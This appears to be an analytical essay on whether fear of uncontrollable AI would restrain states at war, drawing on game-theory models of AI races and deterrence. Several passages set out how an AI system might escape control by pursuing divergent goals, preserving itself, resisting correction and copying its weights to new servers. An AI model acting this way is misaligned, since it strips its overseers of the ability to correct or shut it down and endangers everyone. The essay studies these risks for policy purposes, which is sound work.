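# Would shared fear of uncontrollable AI restrain states at war?

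## The claim and what it would need to be true

States at war sometimes leave a weapon unused even though nobody could stop them from using it. One explanation is that the weapon might harm the side that uses it. The standard example is a biological weapon, which may infect the army that spread it. The claim extends this reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence. It holds that if two states at war each had a powerful AI system, and each feared that its system would escape its control and do damage on both sides, each would hold its system back without a treaty, inspector or court forcing it to.

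Restraint of this sort is self-enforcing, meaning it lasts because each side does better by keeping it, with no outside body to punish a breach. Restraint without a treaty has precedents. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States and the Soviet Union held back on anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War without a formal agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about AI in peacetime in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that halting the most advanced AI development can serve a state's own interest if the state considers losing control bad enough. The wartime claim applies that logic to a conflict that has already started. It also goes further than the more familiar idea that fear helps people write rules. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) credit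 fear of catastrophe with building support for nuclear arms control, but that fear worked through agreements, whereas fear of uncontrollable AI would have to restrain states at war without them.

### Three reasons to leave a weapon unused

Retaliation is harm the enemy does in response to a weapon's use. According to Lamberth and Scharre, fear of retaliation kept Hitler from bombing British cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint collapsed. This fear works only while the enemy can still hit back, so it would not restrain a state that had already destroyed its enemy's bombers.

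A moral or legal norm stops a state from using a weapon because its leaders, soldiers or voters think it wrong, or because a law forbids it. Norms that survive in war usually depend on institutions such as treaties, military courts and parliaments, and they weaken once the enemy breaks them. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report that he found violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that he concluded "unilateral restraint is rare."

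Lamberth and Scharre trace mutual restraint to either fear of retaliation or norms. They do not include blowback, the harm a weapon does to the side that uses it, which works differently. If an enemy could never retaliate and there were no courts or witnesses, fear of retaliation would disappear and norms would lose much of their force, but a commander who expected germs to drift back into his own trenches would still have a reason not to use them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes two cases that show the contrast. The United States kept its germ weapons of the 1960s out of its war plans partly because they might harm friendly troops, while Iraq probably held back because it doubted their effect and feared retaliation.

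If a weapon can harm its user, a state has reason to hold back even when its enemy does not, but Morrow seldom found such unilateral restraint. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because most breaches of the laws of war, such as killing prisoners, do no physical harm to the side that commits them. The claim therefore needs evidence from weapons that can harm their user.

### How an AI system could escape, and whom it would harm

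An uncontrollable AI is a system that its operators cannot reliably predict, correct or shut down once it is running. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop it. Official definitions differ on whether loss of control means that nobody is in control, which matters in war. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as systems operating "outside of anyone's control". An enemy who hijacks a drone fleet causes something close to what the Code describes, but only the fleet's owner suffers. Loss of control endangers both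 belligerents only if nobody is in charge. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for how a system could escape human control. A system may end up with objectives that differ from those its developers intended. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and less interference, so a capable enough system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist correction, even if nobody designed it to be hostile. Researchers call this active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people hand over decisions because their competitors do, or because they trust the system, until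 the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise.

Escape also takes technical ability, but trained models need relatively little hardware to store and run, which makes it easier. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips for training and then run on only a few. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a system could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down, its owner could not stop it by turning off any one machine. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and thinks even these might fail.

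The same facts explain why the harm could reach both belligerents. Copies of a system can run on any suitable computer, and warring states use much the same chips, network protocols and commercial software. A system that resists interference has as much reason to resist the enemy's engineers as its owner's. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public harm that falls on both developer and rival. The comparison with germs rests on this shared vulnerability, since a release by either side would endanger both. Yang (2026) observes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that nuclear arsenals sit in known places under chains of command, unlike most AI risk.

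Whether a loss of control would threaten both sides also depends on its severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reproduces a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with three bands: deviation, which causes harm short of national consequences; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. A supply program that orders the wrong shells is a deviation that affects one army. A bounded loss might spread to the other side, and a strict loss almost certainly would.

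The evidence that systems could do any of this is still thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. They had two studies of autonomous replication, which a system would need to spread like a germ, and the two had conflicting results. However, their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and there have been real incidents since, including one during a model evaluation in July 2026 that involved OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

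### Four meanings of release

Release means using an uncontrollable AI in war and giving it enough access and freedom of action that it could escape control. People use "release" and similar words for at least four different acts, some of which are much more likely than others to cause blowback.

An autonomous weapon on a battlefield, such as a drone that selects and attacks targets without a human decision, may fire on its own side's troops or on civilians. But the harm stays local, because the weapon has one body with limited fuel and ammunition, and its software has little opportunity to copy itself elsewhere. Kritski and Almeida also worry that errors by such systems could escalate a war. That danger does fall on both sides, but it comes from the enemy's retaliation.

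A self-directed cyber agent is software that breaks into computers and chooses its own next target. On open networks blowback is plausible, because the agent is designed to break into protected machines and moves through infrastructure that both belligerents use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise is evidence that planners take this possibility seriously, but not that it will happen. The harm would probably fall unevenly. A country whose banks, hospitals and power stations all depend on the internet has more to lose than a poorer enemy, and a government that has cut its vital systems off from outside networks may think itself safe.

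A general system might instead receive authority over an army's plans or a state's research. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists what such authority gives a system with hidden objectives: more information, more power to issue orders, and the autonomy to act without approval. A command system that pursued its own objectives would first harm the army using it, which the enemy may welcome. Blowback is therefore plausible, but a shared vulnerability is plausible only if the system controls weapons that endanger everyone or escapes the headquarters. Research authority is more dangerous to third parties and enemies. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress merely by running, without another huge training effort, and so help to produce successors that nobody can contain.

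The remaining case is a race to build artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Blowback is most plausible here and would reach furthest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a conflict that might turn nuclear, and losing human control of the system. It ranks the last as possibly far worse than the others. But the prize is also largest here. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes and keep that position indefinitely, and notes that adversaries might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining one. In such a race, development alone could lead to release, since the system could escape from the laboratory before any general ordered it into battle.

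Whether states deploy or ban autonomous drones therefore does not test the claim. The claim depends on whether shared fear leads them to hold back in the AI race and in their use of cyber agents and research systems, and perhaps of command systems that control the most destructive weapons.

### The five conditions

For fear of blowback to restrain both belligerents, five things have to hold together.

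1. Release harms the releaser. A cyber agent that one state aims at its enemy's power grid also spreads into the first state's hospitals and banks.
2. Both sides believe so. Generals in each capital look at their own test results and conclude that they could not call the system back.
3. Neither side can shield itself. No software patch, firewall or isolated network would keep the releaser's own army and economy running.
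4. The harm weighs with those who decide. A president who expects to govern for ten more years dreads a disaster that would strike in the third.
5. The expected gain from release is smaller than the expected harm. A state that could win a border province by release, at a serious risk to its whole economy, leaves the province alone.

The first condition matters because a false fear would restrain a government only until someone tested it. Disbelief in a real danger is worse for the claim, because the side that does not believe in it will release its system and the other side's caution will have achieved nothing. A modest improvement in control, real or apparent, would also remove part of the reason for restraint. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that germ weapons would become more attractive to states if AI tools made them more predictable and easier to aim, and the same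 ought to be true of AI systems.

Whether fear restrains a state depends partly on how it weighs gain against harm. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race to superintelligence, describes a state that is 90% confident of controlling the system and assigns 10% to a loss of control that threatens human survival. Let G be the state's gain if control holds and H the harm if it fails, both measured against the outcome of holding back. Releasing the system has a positive expected value when 0.9G is larger than 0.1H, so the state holds back only if it rates the harm at more than nine times the gain. Human extinction would seem to meet that condition, but a crippled power grid, weighed against defeat in a war, may well not. If the leaders put the chance of losing control at 1%, the harm has to be more than 99 times the gain. This calculation also assumes that holding back keeps the state safe, which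 is true only if the enemy holds back too. Formal models mainly address what happens when the enemy might not.

Each of the main objections challenges one condition the claim depends on. A leader close to defeat may see a wild gamble as better than losing, so the possible harm no longer outweighs the possible gain. Leaders may give little weight to later harm, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases. Officers or engineers may also overestimate what they can control, and so not fear a real danger.

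### Why war is the hard case

In peacetime, rivals who share a fear can discuss it, inspect each other's facilities and build some trust, but war prevents most of this. Barnett writes that a direct military conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and that leaders who came to see AI as an existential threat would find it extraordinarily hard to rebuild the channels they needed. Those channels are already limited. According to the accounts Yang draws on, after the September 2026 summit the proposed US–China line for AI incidents amounted to an open line between the American Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no standing technical body behind it.

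AI is hard to inspect even when states are at peace. A "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one, and Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left. Inspection also exposes weaknesses that the other side could exploit, and few governments will accept that in the middle of a war. A state at war also could not prove that it had destroyed a dangerous model because, as Barnett explains, ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and nobody knows how to verify that all of them are gone.

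A defender of the claim can reply that self-enforcing restraint does not need any of this. The reply works if each side would hold back whatever the other did. But if either side would hold back only while it expected the enemy to do the same, its decision depends on guessing the fears of a government that hides its test results and has strong reasons to lie.

War may also change how much risk an army will accept. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict encourages hasty deployment, because safety work takes time and reduces performance, and that it tempts governments to give AI systems wider permissions. They expect war to make problems harder to detect, trace and stop, since nobody may have safe access to the machines. They are writing about wars other than those between great powers, and they call this the most speculative part of their study. They also say war could have the opposite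 effect, because failure in battle is so damaging that commanders may come to distrust any new system they cannot predict and prefer a slower one that works. They leave open which tendency is stronger, to be settled by observing how armies use such systems.

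## Formal models: when a shared catastrophe restrains both sides, and when it does not

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can account for an enemy that may release its own system. Several recent papers apply it to a race between the United States and China for superintelligence or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Most conclude that a bad enough shared catastrophe could restrain both countries, but one concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Much of the disagreement is over whether a side that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely, and a small made-up example shows why this matters.

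### An even war with two dangerous systems

Two states are fighting an even war. Each values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so the war is worth 0.5 to each as long as neither releases its AI system. If only one side releases its system, there is a 10% chance of loss of control, in which case nobody wins and both sides get −C. If control is kept, the releasing side's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and the enemy's falls to 0.2. C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory, so at C = 0 losing control is as bad as losing the war.

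A side that releases alone gets 0.8 with probability 0.9 and −C with probability 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.72 − 0.1C. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.5. The two payoffs are equal at C = 2.2. At or above that value, mutual restraint is stable, meaning neither side gains by breaking it alone. Below it, each side does better by releasing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual release. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides release even though both may be badly frightened.

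If the enemy has released its system, or certainly will, a side that holds back wins only one time in five when the enemy keeps control, so it gets 0.18 − 0.1C. If it releases its own system in response, the war is even again, but two systems are loose. If the escape of one system doesn't change the chance that the other escapes, both stay under control with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total risk is then 19%, and each side gets 0.405 − 0.19C. Holding back is the better response once C exceeds 2.5.

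| Own choice | Enemy holds back | Enemy releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0.18 − 0.1C |
| Release, independent risks | 0.72 − 0.1C | 0.405 − 0.19C |
| Release, second release adds no risk | 0.72 − 0.1C | 0.45 − 0.1C |

When C is between 2.2 and 2.5, the two sides are in a trust game, in which each prefers restraint if the other holds back and release if it does not. At C = 2.3, a side that breaks mutual restraint lowers its payoff from 0.5 to 0.49. If its enemy releases, it gets −0.032 by releasing too and −0.05 by holding back. Above 2.5, neither side needs to trust the other, because restraint is best whatever the enemy does.

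In the bottom row of the table, a second release adds no risk. Answering a release then gives 0.45 − 0.1C and holding back gives 0.18 − 0.1C, so answering is better by 0.27 whatever the value of C. Mutual restraint is still stable when C is above 2.2, but holding back is never the better reply to a release, so the two sides stay in a trust game however terrible the catastrophe.

Most real cases would presumably fall somewhere between these two. If a second release adds q to the total risk, holding back is the better reply once C reaches 0.27/q − 0.5. That threshold is 2.5 if the second release adds 9 percentage points of risk, 4.9 if it adds 5, and 26.5 if it adds 1. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how much danger one's own release adds to the danger that already exists. It might add little if both armies ran nearly the same system, since the flaw that let one escape would probably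 let the other escape too. Two armies could plausibly end up in that position through theft. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a rival could keep pace in the race by stealing a model's weights.

### Models in which fear can restrain both sides

People who want their own country to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* in order to reject it. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this dominance defines a prisoner's dilemma, rather than the bad joint outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs overrate the prize and underrate the risks.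 They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

*The Manhattan Trap* orders the payoffs differently. Mutual restraint gives each state 10, racing alone gives 2, mutual racing gives each 1, and being left behind gives 0. (This assumes the printed table lists the column player's payoff first, since only that reading makes it a trust game.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine.

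The argument for ranking racing alone so far below mutual restraint starts from an assumption made by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would let its first owner overwhelm every other military. A system that can beat every army can also beat its owner's army if it escapes, and a sudden military lead of that size would require very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. The risk of losing control therefore grows with the military advantage. In the even war, suppose release made victory certain instead of 80% likely. At a 10% risk of losing control, C would have to reach 4 before mutual restraint was stable. If the same increase in power also doubled the risk to 20%, a C of 1.5 would be enough.

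In the paper's own example, the United States builds superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control of it. It does so because it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it regards Chinese domination as exactly as bad as a loss of control. This is the even war at C = 0, where nothing is worse than defeat, so fear of the system cannot restrain either side. *The Manhattan Trap* avoids this conclusion by denying that China's choice is fixed. If each government would rather nobody built superintelligence, a government that trusts the other to abstain will abstain too.

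*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two identical players deciding whether to race. According to the summary in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), safe development by both sides becomes a stable outcome when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The even war has the same kind of threshold at C = 2.2, where a prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust game. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), analyses a series of race games, then adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

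Roussel and colleagues give the most detailed version. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, is 1 if the winner takes everything. Catastrophe gives both states −C, on the same scale as in the even war. Racing improves a state's odds of finishing first, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. That 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, so it records opinion and not any measured rate. A state that pauses works with full safety and can still finish first. With s = 0.85 for a state that races and s = 1 for one that pauses, the expected payoff of state i against state j is

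P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Comparing the payoffs of racing and pausing gives four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they admit that the race will probably end in ruin. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

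Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, for two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Safe Harmony when it is above about 8.9, and Trust in between. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint that may not win is less tempting. Shrinking the winner's advantage also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7 and the lower level of uncertainty.

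Subversion occurs only in an unequal contest, and it counts against the claim that shared fear restrains both sides. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, then for C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses even when the laggard races, because it still has a good chance of winning. The laggard races even when the frontrunner pauses. Both attach the same cost to catastrophe, but the difference in what they stand to gain is enough to break the restraint. The even-war case excludes this difference by construction, though few wars are even.

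### The cancellation effect

Tan's model leads to the opposite conclusion. Two states compete to deploy AGI. V is the value of the system, I the cost of building it, S the share of the value that the follower gets (close to 0 if the winner takes all), and π the probability that the deployed system does what its makers want. Time spent on safety research raises π. If the system fails, each state suffers a cost D. The state that deploys gets

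L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the state that does not gets

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower saves the building cost I, but it bears the full expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because a runaway system would harm both countries. Each state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. To find that point, Tan sets L equal to F:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is on both sides, so it drops out and leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I. A state therefore deploys once V exceeds

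V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π],

and D appears nowhere in that expression. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state that ignored its rival and only asked whether deployment was worth its own risk would set L equal to 0 instead, and would wait until V exceeded

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the suicide region. A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

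For example, if the winner takes all (S = 0), π = 0.9 and I = 9, each state deploys once the prize is worth more than 10. If the loss from catastrophe, D, is 100, deployment is worth its own risk only when the prize exceeds about 21, so the suicide region runs from 10 to about 21. If D is 1,000, the region runs from 10 to about 121. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which states act against their own interest, but does not deter them from deploying. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion stands.) Tan adds that a limited AI disaster, the "warning shot" that some people hope would make governments more cautious, would only raise their estimate of D and so leave the deployment threshold unchanged.

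The algebra is right. Whether it applies depends on F, the payoff of a state whose rival has deployed. The comparison leaves out the world in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges this, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race has begun, when each player can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is "the default". In the even war, this means reading the bottom row of the right-hand column and ignoring the left-hand column.

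Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, so waiting is worth about 0. The same calculation then gives a first-strike threshold of [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which equals V_S with S = 0 and rises with D. The catastrophe therefore deters a state that expects nothing to happen if it holds back, but it cancels out of the calculation if the state expects its rival to act and run the same risk.

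Tan also looks for ways to stop the cancellation, and one of them applies to blowback. If a regulator made the deploying state post a bond that it would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, that penalty would appear in L but not in F, and the threshold would rise with it. Warring states have no such regulator, but a weapon that harms its user more than the enemy imposes the same kind of private loss. Suppose that in the even war a second release adds no shared risk, but a state that releases its system suffers an extra loss K if control fails, because the system sits inside its own networks. Once K exceeds 2.7, a state does better to leave the enemy's release unanswered. Germs that drift back into the trenches of the army that spread them impose this kind of loss. An AI catastrophe that fell on everyone equally would not, even though equal exposure is supposed to be what makes the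 AI case so strong.

### Does holding back lower the total risk?

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, pausing while a rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly. If two equal rivals both race, the chance is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins about 82% of the time (at the lower level of uncertainty), so the chance falls to about 12%. The pause lowers the risk by less than three percentage points, which is why C has to be so large before pausing against a racing rival makes sense. In Tan's model, the follower's restraint doesn't lower its risk at all, because it inherits the leader's risk in full.

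Fear of catastrophe can also push a state to deploy. A state may believe that its own system is safer than its rival's, so that standing aside makes catastrophe more likely. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the saviour premium and sets it at D(π_self − π_rival), so it grows with the cost of catastrophe, D. With the numbers above and a catastrophe cost of 100, a state that gives itself a 90% chance of keeping control and its rival 80% would deploy even for a worthless prize. Both governments can reason this way at once, but then at least one of them has misjudged its own control or its rival's.

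*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two countries developing AI, with the leader six months ahead of the follower. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each country's programme carries its own monthly chance of catastrophe, which falls as safety research accumulates. Gan calculates every outcome under two rules. Under the first, all danger ends when either country finishes, for example because the winner shuts down the other's programme. Under the second, both programmes run to completion, and each stays dangerous until it finishes.

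| | Danger ends when one country finishes | Both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The absolute probabilities deserve little weight, because Gan takes the main input, a 75% chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained programme, from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and describes the result as a scenario, not an estimate. The differences between cases are more interesting. If finishing first ends the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 29% when the leader pauses alone for 12 months, almost as low as the 27% when both countries pause together. If the rival's programme continues regardless, pausing alone barely helps. Gan says that what happens after one side wins is an assumption.

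Restraint can also backfire in the simulation. If only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe, ignoring the rival, falls from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling slows the leader late, when systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up at that stage. The chance of a catastrophe from either programme rises from 80% to 97%.

War seems closer to the case in which each system adds its own danger. Tan's race ends when somebody deploys, but a war continues after one army releases a cyber agent. If the other army responds with its own, two systems are running on the world's networks, and each could escape. In that respect, war looks somewhat more favorable to self-enforcing restraint than the race does. This advantage shrinks the more the two systems share flaws, and they might have a good deal in common, since in Gan's scenario about 81% of the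 follower's initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader.

### When each side must see what the other does

If C is high enough that restraint is each side's best choice whatever the enemy does, restraint is fully self-enforcing and neither side needs to watch the other. In the even war, this requires independent risks and a C of at least 2.5.

In a trust game, a state must judge what the enemy will do, but it need not be certain. In the hardest case, a second release adds no risk, and C cancels from the choice of whether to answer a release. Even then, a state that does not yet know whether the enemy will release should hold back if it puts the chance of enemy restraint at 0.27/(0.05 + 0.1C) or more. That threshold is 77% at C = 3, 49% at C = 5, 26% at C = 10 and 13% at C = 20. The size of the catastrophe therefore still matters as long as the enemy's choice is uncertain.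 Tan's result holds for a state that takes the enemy's release as given, but does not carry over to one that is merely worried about it.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that checks on a ban need not be reliable, because the more both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence each needs that the other is complying. It also suggests that two governments might trust each other simply because each knows the other is rational. That seems optimistic, because each would also have to believe that the other considered catastrophe very bad, and that the other believed the same of it. The paper points out that satellites would see the huge data centres being built in a race to superintelligence, but they would have nothing comparable to photograph if a copy of a finished model were running on a few machines.

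Below C = 2.2, fear alone does not restrain either side, and mutual restraint needs detection backed by a response. Gan models this case for two countries that have agreed to pause. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If a country knows that the race will restart if its cheating is discovered, a 32% chance of discovery before it catches up is enough to deter it, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring can therefore be mediocre, but it has to detect cheating in time, and the time available shrinks. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating at the outset needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, while one that starts two years later needs less than six. With Gan's monitoring costs, the agreement stops being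 worth keeping after about 19 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never start.

The threat to respond must also be believable, and extreme danger can make it less so. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause against 80% for a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a cheat with a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. The same problem would arise in a war between a state with a very high C and one with a C below 2.2. The fearful state would hold back whatever happened, and the other would release because it had no retaliation to fear.

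Better information can even trigger a release. Tan predicts that perfect monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from success, since neither would see a reason to hurry. But a lagging state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system at once and regard this as self-defence. For two armies, then, monitoring would have a steadying effect if it showed the enemy's restraint, but could provoke a release if it showed that the enemy was ready.

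Some proposals would build the assurance into hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip that could verify how the chip had been used. They note that most such goals need some assurance that every relevant actor complies. They expect the scheme to require jointly trusted designs, an international body and observers at the factories, and they warn that a single compromised device might be enough to let a powerful model out. Two states could hardly set this up while fighting each other. Hardware installed before a war might keep working, but restraint that relied on it would no longer be unsupervised.

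### From a race to a war

None of these models describes two armies already in combat, and several things change when the fighting has started.

The most obvious difference between a race and a war is the value of restraint. Mutual restraint in a race leaves both countries roughly as they were, but in a war it means the fighting continues, which is worth 0.5 to each side only if they are evenly matched. A side that expects to lose gets much less from restraint, so it has more reason to gamble.

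War also weakens some of the peacetime reasons for restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* lists three risks of racing: war between great powers, loss of control, and a dangerous concentration of power in the winning state. If two great powers are already at war, the first is a reason for restraint only insofar as racing could escalate the war. Loss of control then has to provide most of the deterrence, so C has to be larger than the peacetime argument would suggest.

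Tan's model of a contest already under way does not necessarily fit a war in which neither side has released. Two armies can fight for years with a weapon in store that neither has used, and during that time the left-hand column of the table still matters and the size of the catastrophe can still deter. The cancellation argument applies once one side has released, or once the other is convinced that it will. Deterrence is therefore vulnerable to error, since a false report of an enemy release would have the same effect as a true one. The risk of error is especially high with cyber agents, because an army may not know for weeks whose software is in its networks, or whether anyone is still directing it.

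Belligerents could also attack the enemy's AI system, an option the models leave out. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that a state losing a peacetime race would consider attacking its rival's data centres, at the risk of starting a war. States already at war have less to lose from such an attack. A side that could destroy the enemy's system would not need to respond to its release by releasing its own, and it would lower the total risk rather than add to it, provided that no copies had got out. But the threat of such an attack also gives the enemy a reason to use its system before losing it. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

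Finally, Roussel and colleagues model the choice as made only once, though they admit that a sequence of choices would be more realistic. They expect that pausing would then be rational only until the gains from further safety work fell below the gains from moving first. Two armies in a long war would face the choice again every month. If each had a 1% chance per month of deciding to release, for whatever reason, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be about 38%.

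## Theory of the three objections: desperation, discounting and misjudged control

In the even war, a side prefers mutual restraint to releasing alone once C, the harm from catastrophe relative to the gap between defeat and victory, reaches 2.2. That threshold assumes that both sides are equally likely to win, that a loss of control does harm at once, and that both sides know the risk is 10%. The three main objections to the claim are, in effect, that real belligerents would not meet these assumptions.

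The same comparison covers most of what follows. Let p be a side's chance of winning if it holds back, r its chance of winning if it releases and keeps control, and k the risk that it loses control. If the enemy holds back, release pays (1 − k)r − kC, so holding back is at least as good when

C ≥ [(1 − k)r − p] / k.

In the even war, p is 0.5, r is 0.8 and k is 0.1, which gives 2.2.

### Leaders who expect to lose

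Suppose one side's army is collapsing. It has a 10% chance of winning, and release would raise that to 50% if control held. Release is then worth 0.45 − 0.1C and holding back is worth 0.1, so restraint needs a C of at least 3.5, compared with 2.2 for an evenly matched army. Most of the increase comes from the larger gain, since release now adds 40 percentage points instead of 30. The rest comes from having less to lose, since a catastrophe takes away a 10% chance of victory instead of a 50% chance. By contrast, an army with a 90% chance of victory gains nothing by releasing at a 10% risk of losing control, even if C is 0, because the risk reduces its chance of winning by at least as much as release could add.

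C also depends on how bad defeat is. Suppose a government rates catastrophe 10 units below victory. If it rates defeat 2 units below victory, catastrophe is 8 units below defeat, four times the gap between victory and defeat, so C is 4. If defeat is 5 units below victory, C is 1. If defeat is 10 units below, C is 0, and a worse catastrophe makes no difference as long as the leaders still rate defeat as equally bad. The collapsing army would then do better to release at any risk of losing control below 80%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists among the dangers of a military AI race that actors may risk extinction rather than accept their own defeat.

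Leaders may rate defeat this badly even when their country would recover from it. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a losing leader takes a very risky step because defeat is already nearly as bad as the step's worst outcome. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace it to how much less voters know about a foreign war than heads of state do. Voters cannot tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it, so they judge only the result and discourage reckless wars by removing leaders whose wars fail. But once a war is going badly, a leader who stops fighting will lose office, while one who continues might still win, so the leader continues a war that well-informed voters would end.

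Release could appeal to such a leader for the same reason. In the example of the collapsing army, a leader who cares only about staying in power, and who will lose it if the war is lost, raises the chance of keeping it from 10% to 45% by releasing. The public might even punish caution. Downs and Rocke point out that well-meaning leaders may lose office after making the best possible decision in a difficult case. This could easily happen to a president who held back a dangerous AI system and then lost the war, because almost nobody who saw the defeat would have seen the test results.

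Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, studied what happens to leaders after a defeat. Only leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between democracies and dictatorships, were likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lost moderately or disastrously. They therefore have little reason to accept a moderate defeat. Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

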